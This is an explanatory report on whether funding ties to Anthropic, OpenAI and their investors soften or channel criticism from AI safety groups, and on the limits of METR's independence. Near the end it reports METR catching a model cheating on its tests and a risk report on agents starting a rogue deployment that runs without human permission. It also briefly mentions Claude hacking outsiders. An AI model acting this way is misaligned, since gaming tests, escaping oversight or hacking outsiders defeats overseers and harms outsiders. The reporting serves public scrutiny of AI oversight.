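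Berger also rejects the idea that Coefficient represents Anthropic's interests. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith. He argued that philanthropy should pay for safety work because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Coefficient's accounts so far support his claim about Anthropic. It directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and only a little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna funded with Facebook wealth.

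That could change when Anthropic's employees can sell their shares. Coefficient has reorganised to attract outside donors, and its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025. Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for much of their giving. According to Pollard, Berger does not expect Coefficient to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". Berger told Smith that nobody could predict how much would come from so many separate donors. Coefficient could let outsiders track any change by publishing each year how much of its AI safety budget comes from people who own shares in AI companies.

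## Have these ties softened criticism of AI companies?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, campaigners and technology executives called it "not a safe AI company" in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement criticised Anthropic for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The Center particularly objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February.

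Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, has said that some groups privately backed the statement but feared that signing it would harm their relationships or funding. If he is right, this is an influence effect, because those groups would have spoken out without the ties. His account may be the closest thing to direct evidence that ties have softened criticism in AI safety.

Hendrycks's account of groups that feared losing grants is second-hand, and he did not name the groups, so nobody can ask them about it. As the statement's organiser, he was well placed to hear such fears, but he also had a reason to present its support as wider than its list of names. A group can also fear losing a grant without any threat from the funder, and no such threat has become public.

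### Who signed, and who pays them?

Several signatories lead groups that have taken money from Coefficient Giving or from early investors in Anthropic:

| Signatory | Group | Relevant funding |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution | $160 million from Coefficient |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Past grants from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called |
| Nate Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Past grants from Open Philanthropy |
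| Holly Elmore | PauseAI US | Grants from Jaan Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute |
| Max Tegmark | Future of Life Institute | Mostly a 2021 gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin |

Irving's signature is the most informative, because Resolution's grant is so large. If grantees generally believed that Coefficient punished attacks on Anthropic, we would not expect Irving to have signed. He may have felt safe because Coefficient had already promised the money, whereas a small group waiting for a renewal might be more cautious. Hendrycks's signature is less informative, because past grants can't be taken away.

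Some signatories also had their own reasons to criticise Anthropic. Hendrycks has advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and one of xAI's co-founders signed, as did the heads of several other technology companies. A person with ties to one AI company can attack another quite safely, so these signatories took less of a risk, though their interests don't make the criticism wrong.

### Why a missing name proves little

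An early list of signatories included nobody from METR, Redwood Research or Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI laws. Fear of criticising AI companies is a poor explanation for Encode's absence, because Nathan Calvin of Encode had publicly criticised Anthropic at length only weeks before.

People could have had many other reasons not to sign. They might have agreed that Anthropic was unsafe but thought it safer than its rivals, which the statement did not single out. They might not have wanted to appear beside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and who also signed. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to test Anthropic's models, which is a separate problem from funding. Others may have signed later or never been invited.

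The Center for AI Safety could investigate why some groups didn't sign without identifying any of them. Suppose it had invited 30 groups whose donors own Anthropic shares and 30 whose donors don't, and that 6 of the first 30 signed and 15 of the second. The gap would suggest softening, though the groups with Anthropic donors might just think better of the company. An anonymous survey could ask the 24 of those groups that didn't sign whether they agreed with the text. If most of them did, Hendrycks's explanation would look much stronger.

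### PauseAI's missing grant

PauseAI US campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most powerful AI. Elmore charges that Coefficient refused to fund it for Anthropic's sake. Elmore knows firsthand that Open Philanthropy gave what seemed "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, but is inferring the motive. An earlier appeal for donations gave the vaguer explanation that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". A funder worried about looking extreme in Washington would have had a political reason to refuse even if it owned no Anthropic shares.

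Tallinn's fund is also evidence against the simple claim that industry ties soften criticism. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and his fund has supported PauseAI US, which wants to halt Anthropic's main business. But the support was unreliable. After several smaller grants, PauseAI US received nothing in the fund's main 2024 round and had to appeal for donations to keep operating past the end of the year.

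There is better evidence of channelling, where funders steer a movement toward moderate, professional work. Elmore projected an annual budget of about $440,000 for PauseAI US, and Coefficient's November 2025 grant to Redwood was 83 times as large. Gates (2026), who founded a grassroots group, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that such groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field. Funders might reply that research is a better use of money than protests. Either way, a politician who listens to the whole field will hear much more from researchers than from protesters.

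### An investor's doubts

One of Tallinn's critics told him online that investing in an AI company can look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to criticise the company later. Tallinn agreed. He said that worry about signalling approval had made him hesitate before investing in Anthropic, and that he had discussed it with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. But he was not convinced that the world would clearly have been better if he had declined. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who chose not to invest, also wanted to avoid signalling approval and worried about becoming biased in Anthropic's favour.

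This is useful testimony that investors notice the pressure, but Tallinn did not say that he had kept quiet because of it. In 2023, two years after investing, he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems. His name was missing from the early list of signatories in November 2026, but as with anyone else, that absence proves little.

### Could the field soften without anyone intending it?

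In March 2026 a writer on an effective altruism forum argued that Anthropic's wealth could weaken oversight of the company even if every donor was sincere. The writer called this "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for bad outcomes that nobody chose. The argument has six steps, and the evidence for the later ones is much weaker:

| Step | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism made AI safety a priority, and some of its followers joined AI companies | Documented |
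| Some of those companies made their employees rich | Documented |
| The employees will give much of the money to charities that the movement recommends | Documented pledges, but few payments so far |
| Those charities will include groups that judge Anthropic | Inference, though Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also thinks it could happen |
| Donors will favour work that lets Anthropic carry on as before | Inference |
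| The groups will become less able to publish findings that threaten Anthropic | Inference |

The fifth step depends on thousands of employees having similar preferences. The writer thinks they will, because they share friends, information, advice about giving and a financial interest in Anthropic. But drug company employees sometimes donate to the industry's critics, as the writer concedes, and some Anthropic employees may do the same.

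One could object that people are entitled to fund what they believe in. The writer replies that a field is captured once its funding makes it less able to publish damaging findings, even if it has none to publish. But that describes lost independence rather than capture, since the groups may not be serving the company.

The argument is mainly about the future, because most of the employees' money can't arrive before spring 2027. The money therefore can't explain much of what safety groups have said so far, but the hope of receiving it might. Patent examiners, for example, were lenient to law firms that had not yet hired them.

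The writer made predictions, which is unusual in this debate. If the worry is justified, money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years. Groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should also grow more slowly than the field as a whole. The writer would admit to being wrong if more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry and groups' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic. The growth prediction is a weaker test than it looks, because funders might dislike binding limits for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

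### Criticism of Anthropic's bill

In October 2026 a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, and safety advocates attacked it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin included the bill in a list of nine criticisms of the company, objecting that it would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. He also criticized Anthropic for dropping its pause commitments and for a letter to Congress in which the company blamed a misconfiguration after Claude had hacked outsiders.

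Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin publicly and at length. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter better, but defended the changes to its safety policy as necessary flexibility. He also listed steps the company had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, such as supporting SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to report on safety.

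This conduct is documented, and it concerned things Anthropic cared about and couldn't easily ignore. It shows that at least some advocates can criticise Anthropic's political plans without losing its attention, but it doesn't show whether others held back.

Some Anthropic staff have also publicly criticised the company's course, but often as they left. Fortune (2026) compares the resignations of Mrinank Sharma in February 2026 and Jacob Coxon in September with earlier departures from Google and OpenAI. People who resign give up a salary to speak, which makes them more credible. But we can't infer from their example how free their former colleagues feel to speak.

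### The opposite charge

Coxon's resignation brought AI risk to a huge audience, and critics soon accused safety groups of serving Anthropic. The Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) on 17 September. The commentator Kevin Bass had made the charge more fully on X three days earlier.

Bass (2026) claims that the foundation Good Ventures holds Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, and that their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. Good Ventures funds much of the field. Bass concludes that METR can't afford to harm Anthropic. Bass also concludes that the same funders pay the Tarbell Center, which supports AI journalists, to spread alarm that creates demand for evaluators like METR and for the regulation Anthropic wants.

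Some of Bass's claims are right. Moskovitz's Anthropic shares are in a nonprofit, though he has not named it. Anthropic does want regulation, and has given $40 million to a political group that supports regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle that regulation can benefit a company because "it hinders your competitors". But Bass also writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", although METR refuses money from AI companies.

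The claim that the groups serve Anthropic's aims is an inference, and needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that they go easy on it. The best evidence comes from cases where Anthropic and the groups want different things. Leicht observes in *Anthropic Against Itself* that Anthropic usually asks for weaker rules than safety groups do, but stronger ones than the rest of the industry. Advocates attacked Anthropic's bill, and the leaders of several groups signed a statement accusing the company of seeking regulation for its own benefit. If the groups worked for Anthropic, they should have welcomed the bill.

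Anthropic could still gain from groups it doesn't control. Their stricter demands might make its own bill look moderate (a radical flank effect). Leicht also suggests that Anthropic helps these groups, because its support makes a law look less hostile to industry.

Bass's theory is hard to test because it can account for opposite findings. On this theory, METR protects the value of Anthropic's shares if it reports that a model is fairly safe, and a journalist who reports that the model is dangerous feeds the demand for regulation. Bass would need to say what the groups would do differently if they were independent. The March essay also started from Anthropic's wealth but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about METR, predicting that its budget might grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to the company.

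The Tarbell Center's donors are a more complicated group than the charge suggests. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC disclosed Tarbell's funding from the Future of Life Institute, whose chair and president later signed the statement against Anthropic. Tarbell says that its donors have no control over what its fellows write and that it doesn't choose fellows for their ideology. Even so, paying for more AI journalists will probably produce more stories about AI risk, just as Coca-Cola's money went to health organisations that wrote mostly about exercise. This selection effect could shift public opinion without anyone telling a reporter what to write.

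Other versions of the charge rely more on association. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to METR partly because METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR depends on Anthropic. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026), Curi and Caputo obtained a memo, circulated in the White House, in which one of Donald Trump's political advisers called Anthropic's family and philanthropic ties "the Anthropic knot". Anthropic has tried to distance itself from effective altruism, and Amodei denies being a member, though he signed the movement's giving pledge.

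Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (October 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI down. Many safety groups openly call for a slowdown. Planning a campaign together is ordinary advocacy, so it would support the charge only if Anthropic had directed the campaign or the groups had hidden Anthropic's role.

### Who spread the charge?

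In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) looked at the accounts promoting these attacks on X. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and criticism of METR. All nine became more frequent immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups with links to the AI industry or the White House, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that oppose AI regulation.

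Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a well-funded influence campaign applies to the accusers as well as their targets. He acknowledged that some of the people who posted most had no known ties to the industry, and that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too. He runs The Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct, and he later signed the statement against Anthropic.

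His method can show who took part in the backlash but not how much of it they caused, because he picked accounts that were already promoting it. The sudden increase could also have happened without coordination, since it followed a resignation that 173 million people may have seen. Evidence of payment would be stronger. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from Johnston's organisation, reports that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to share mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

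None of this shows whether the charge is true. A company's allies can have selfish reasons for pointing out a real conflict of interest, and Moskovitz's shares give him the same financial interest no matter who mentions them.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

AI companies have used questions about funding against their critics. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised it. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI at the time over its move away from its nonprofit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him.

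*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said several groups had opposed OpenAI's restructuring after Musk sued, which raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". If Musk had secretly paid for the opposition, the public would have had good reason to know.

But OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, a state law with no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. Calvin, who received a subpoena at home from a sheriff's deputy, replied that Encode had no communications with Musk to hand over. Johnston, whose group was also subpoenaed, joked that he wished Musk did fund them. He complained that OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices the group had talked to about the restructuring.

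Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit that OpenAI did not subpoena, thought the company wanted to silence its critics and discourage others from speaking out. We can't be sure that was OpenAI's intention, but some people were afraid. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas publicly and said he might be risking his whole career.

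So the fear of speaking that Hendrycks described a year later is plausible, but industry money isn't its only possible cause. A small group with no industry donors can still face legal bills it can't afford. The episode also gives groups a reason to publish their donors' names before anyone demands them, since a company would then find it harder to present such demands as a search for hidden funding.

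### Influence or selection?

The evidence so far suggests that funders have shaped criticism more by choosing which groups to support than by softening what those groups say. Groups with money from Coefficient or from Anthropic's investors have criticised Anthropic on matters important to it. The main evidence that ties stopped other groups from doing so comes from groups that Hendrycks mentions but doesn't name. By contrast, funders have clearly given far more to research and professional policy work than to protest.

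Anthropic's interests don't necessarily explain that preference. Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety research in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so shares in Anthropic can't have been its original reason for supporting such work. The shares might still have strengthened that support. To find out, outsiders would need to see which advocacy groups Coefficient has turned down, what those groups wanted and what reasons it recorded at the time.

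Researchers will be able to test this better when Anthropic employees' money arrives in 2027. Before then, they could record what each safety group says about a pause, Anthropic's bill and the conduct of each large AI company. Some groups will receive the new money before others. If a group softens its criticism of Anthropic after a grant, but not its criticism of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that would be good evidence of influence. If the groups keep their positions while the milder ones grow fastest, selection is the better explanation.

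Researchers would need to record the groups' positions well before spring, because some may change what they say as soon as they expect the money.

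## What happens when AI companies fund advocacy directly?

Most of the AI industry's money for safety work has reached groups indirectly, through founders, investors and employees who give to charity. But AI companies and their executives also fund campaigns directly, as three companies did with the teachers' academy. The company makes all the decisions in some of these campaigns and is one of many donors in others.

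### A coalition that OpenAI created

OpenAI had the most control over the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which grew out of a fight in California over children's use of chatbots. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict that use. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, had sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. Common Sense Media then proposed a similar law as a ballot measure, and OpenAI responded with a rival measure that largely repeated existing law.

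In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. CalMatters (2026) reports that the act would have made chatbot developers estimate users' ages and submit to independent safety audits, and would have banned advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media gave up two of its proposals, a ban on smartphones in schools and a ban on minors using chatbots that can talk about sex explicitly.

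Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the merged measure and welcomed OpenAI's "full support". The measure went well beyond OpenAI's own proposal, so bargaining had evidently won concessions from the company. But other child-safety advocates thought Common Sense Media had settled for too little. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter in which two groups warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections. The measure covered only "severe harms", which the groups said left out emotional distress. John Bennett, who ran one of the groups, also objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups it used to lobby alongside. If voters had approved the measure, the law would have been hard to strengthen later.

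In March a wider group of organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were already suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. By then OpenAI and Common Sense Media had put the ballot campaign on hold and were trying to pass a law through the Legislature instead.

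The coalition's job was to collect endorsements. The San Francisco Standard revealed on 1 April that OpenAI was its only funder. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026), a post on a VPN company's blog, summarizes that investigation in detail. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the coalition on 8 January, the day before OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced their deal. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the Act.

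In February, emails to child-safety groups described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required small print on an attached flyer. In March, new emails asked groups to endorse some general principles for child safety, without even that small-print disclosure. When the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, its website listed fourteen member organisations and didn't mention OpenAI. Some journalists also seem to have thought that someone else had started the coalition. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" it.

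Two of the fourteen members resigned when they learned that OpenAI was paying. A third first heard of the company's involvement when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" but did not go as far as calling the emails lies. Josh Golin of Fairplay had refused to join after discovering the connection himself. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, said the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing", which means passing off a company's campaign as a grassroots one.

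OpenAI paid for the coalition and used the nonprofits' names, but nothing in Wilkins's article, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, shows that it paid the nonprofits, so the headline goes too far. The nonprofits had a visible role while OpenAI made the decisions. This is close to what Selznick called formal co-optation, except that some of them didn't know who had co-opted them. The resignations are also unusually direct evidence of what groups would have done had they known about the money. At least two would not have lent their names, although they presumably agreed with the principles.

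OpenAI did not reply when Gizmodo, a technology news site, asked about its role in the coalition. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) claimed "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" and said it had long supported measures to protect young people. The letter does not mention the coalition or the bill that OpenAI's lobbyists had fought the year before.

The letter asked Newsom to sign SB 1119, a chatbot bill from three California lawmakers, one of whom had authored the vetoed bill. Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI Chatbots* (2026) had already praised the three for "putting real limits on manipulation". Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots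 and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability.

OpenAI therefore ended up supporting a law with some of the liability that critics had accused it of trying to avoid. The revolt against the ballot measure may be part of the reason. But OpenAI also praises the law in its letter for letting teenagers keep using chatbots and letting chatbots remember earlier conversations. Someone would have to compare successive drafts of the bill with the dates of OpenAI's meetings to find out whether the coalition helped win those concessions.

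Zukas points to another conflict of interest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, which sells a way to verify users' ages. Altman's interest is real, but Common Sense Media also wanted age checks, so his interest doesn't show why the measure included them.

### Political money

Two networks of political groups fought over AI in the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First Action, founded the same year by former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, supports stronger safeguards. Both work through super PACs, election committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertising but must name their donors.

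Leading the Future's donors are mostly public. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. They give in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections.

Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Transformer reported in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that the only donor the group had publicly disclosed was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that it not be used to "influence federal elections". Public First Action had still passed at least $5.5 million to its three super PACs. Transformer concluded that this money must have come from other donors who chose to stay anonymous.

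To see how that works, suppose someone wants to spend $1 million on electing a Democrat who favours AI safeguards, without anybody knowing:

1. The donor gives the $1 million to Public First Action, which keeps the name private.
2. Public First Action gives the $1 million to Jobs and Democracy, its super PAC for Democratic candidates.
3. Jobs and Democracy tells the Federal Election Commission that it received $1 million from Public First Action.
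4. Jobs and Democracy buys advertisements for the candidate and reports what they cost.

A voter can trace the advertisement back to Public First Action but no further. If the donor had given directly to Jobs and Democracy, their name would be in the public records. Six people had done that, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. The largest of these donors, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 and said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Cohen thought using a nonprofit to keep donors anonymous "seems pretty standard".

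Donor secrecy is standard, but it's awkward for a group that lists transparency among its main aims for AI. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with hidden donors, Build American AI. But Transformer found no sign that it was passing money to super PACs, so voters could learn more about who paid for the industry's election advertising than about who paid for its opponents'. Public First Action's secrecy also makes it harder to rebut the charge that it is a front for Anthropic. If most of its other donors have no connection to the company, naming them would be the best evidence against that charge.

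The condition on Anthropic's gift keeps Anthropic's money out of elections, but the gift may still increase election spending. If Public First Action had planned to spend $5 million from other donors on staff and polling, it could use Anthropic's money for those instead and give the $5 million to the super PACs. The condition also does not apply to Anthropic's executives as individuals. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

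Company money and employees' money don't always go to the same side. In the biggest contest, the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law. Some of OpenAI's highest-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026). These employees sided with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, against OpenAI's president, which is hard to explain by loyalty to their employer.

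Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could call his defeat a win, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The $23 million the two networks spent may have done little to change how the district's next representative would vote on AI.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a backlash from both parties was making the super PACs change tactics. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where the favourite would probably have won anyway. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham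 lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which network supported them, which may reflect a bad year for Republicans more than anything about AI. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and money can affect politicians without winning elections. A member of Congress who saw $8.1 million spent on one primary might avoid the subject of AI, which election results wouldn't show.

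Anthropic can stop donating to Public First Action, but it can't close the group. It is harder to say whether the group would oppose Anthropic, because the two agree about so much. The draft bill that leaked in October would be a good test, since many other safety advocates criticised it.

### Companies and critics in one organisation

A company has less control over an organisation that it funds jointly with its rivals. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practices for AI, and invited charities and universities to join. Company representatives shared its board with people from outside the industry. By the Partnership's own account, companies contribute to its general budget and can't attach their money to particular projects. This makes it harder for a company to buy a finding, but the companies could still jointly decide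 the size of the budget.

In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership. It said that civil society had an ever smaller role there, and that it had seen no sign of the companies changing their attitudes or regularly consulting groups like itself. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which was hard to promote in an organisation that included companies selling the technology. This resembles Gamson's version of co-optation, where opponents accept a group but give it nothing. However, this is one member's account, and others may have got more out of taking part.

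The Partnership continued after the resignation and had 126 partners in 16 countries by 2024. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop safety practices. Unlike the Partnership, which includes charities, the Forum admits only companies. Outsiders are unlikely to mistake it for an independent watchdog, which is an advantage over a mixed body, but they also can't raise objections as members.

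### A foundation that shares its company's board

The OpenAI Foundation, the original nonprofit, kept formal control of OpenAI and a 26% stake in it after the company's restructuring in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) put the foundation's assets at roughly $130 billion in January, which made it the largest nonprofit in the United States. Ransohoff's estimate in May was much higher because the company's value had risen.

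When the Chronicle's article appeared, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreement with California's attorney general required a second director who served only the foundation. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. Christiano is well qualified to spot a dangerous plan, but those nine can outvote the two independent directors whenever they agree.

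Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, asked the Chronicle whether the OpenAI Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". When nonprofit health insurers in California became companies in the 1990s, the state made sure that the money went to separately governed foundations. The OpenAI Foundation also has no obligation to spend a minimum share of its assets, because it is legally a public charity and the rule requiring a 5% annual payout applies to private foundations. On $130 billion, that rule would have required a payout of $6.5 billion.

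In December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits, about 0.03% of its assets. One foundation president called the sum embarrassingly small. But most of those assets are OpenAI shares rather than cash, and the foundation has pledged $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, defends the arrangement by arguing that OpenAI's success makes the foundation's stake more valuable, which leaves more for charity. Shared directors are also useful because they know things about the company that outsiders would struggle to learn. But tying the foundation's wealth to OpenAI's success gives these directors a conflict of interest. If they delayed a profitable model because it was unsafe, they could reduce the value of both the foundation's assets and the company they also run. The Novo Nordisk Foundation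 in Denmark, which controls a large drug company, gets its wealth in a similar way but has a fully independent board, according to critics of OpenAI's structure. A foundation can therefore get its wealth from a company without sharing directors with it.

The grants themselves were unrestricted and look fairly harmless so far. PICO California, a community organising network, received $450,000 while it belonged to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. Its director said that the money came with no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO would stay in the coalition. This is good evidence that the foundation doesn't fund only friendly groups. The evidence would be stronger if PICO had criticised OpenAI on something important after receiving the grant, but its first request was for the foundation to give more. OpenAI had also subpoenaed some of the coalition's members, which gave them a reason for caution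 unrelated to the grants.

Critics were harsher about a separate $2 million programme that OpenAI itself announced for research into AI's harms. They called it "grantwashing", arguing that researchers who accept the money have a conflict of interest and that the sum is too small to study the largest risks.

### How do these groups compare with a company union?

Rockefeller's company could abolish the union it had created. The AI groups vary more:

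| | Who could close it? | Who sets its agenda? | Can outsiders see who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller's company union | The company | Mostly the company | Yes |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI, by ending its funding | OpenAI, after its deal with Common Sense Media | Not from its website |
| Leading the Future | Its leaders, or its donors together | Its leaders, within what donors will fund | Yes, except for its nonprofit |
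| Public First Action | Its leaders, or its donors together | Its leaders, within what donors will fund | Mostly no |
| Partnership on AI | Its board | A board from inside and outside the industry | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board, under the eye of state officials | A board that mostly also runs OpenAI | Yes |

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition is the closest match to the committees Rockefeller funded for his miners. It was worse in one respect, because the miners knew who paid for their committees, while at least three of the coalition's fourteen members joined without knowing about OpenAI's funding.

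American law bans company unions, but it lets a company create a child-safety coalition, pay for all of it and choose what it campaigns for. The main legal limit is disclosure. OpenAI's name appeared in the small print of a flyer, but that was not enough for the groups to realize whose campaign they were joining.

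## Can an evaluator stay independent if a company controls its access?

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the company that built it agrees. The company can also limit what the testers see or insist on approving what they publish.

*Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, an early statement of METR's plans, said its future as an auditor depended partly on whether companies were "keen to work with us". Companies that agree also set the timetable. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had to evaluate OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models quickly and with only simple software around them. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A rushed test therefore tends to make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

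METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June 2026 post about OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions (METR, 2026). But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

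The post still reported that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had tried in the same set-up. This suggests that OpenAI didn't use its approval to remove everything embarrassing, though outsiders can't tell whether it removed anything else. After a similar review for GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato did list what METR had taken out, which was mostly detail about OpenAI's assurances and longer extracts of the model's reasoning.

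### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside frontier companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

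The companies had some control over the process, but less than in earlier evaluations:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. Until it had approved some, it could leave the project silently, for any reason.
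4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, but had no right to approve it.

The fourth step made METR more independent, because a company that disliked its overall conclusion could not stop METR from publishing it. But the third step let companies leave silently, which could make the whole industry look safer than it is. Suppose five companies had joined and METR had found 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15 serious failures, an average of 5. If the company with 15 failures read its private report and left, the public report would cover only the other four, with an average of 2.5. Every sentence in the public report could be true, but readers would not know that anything was missing.

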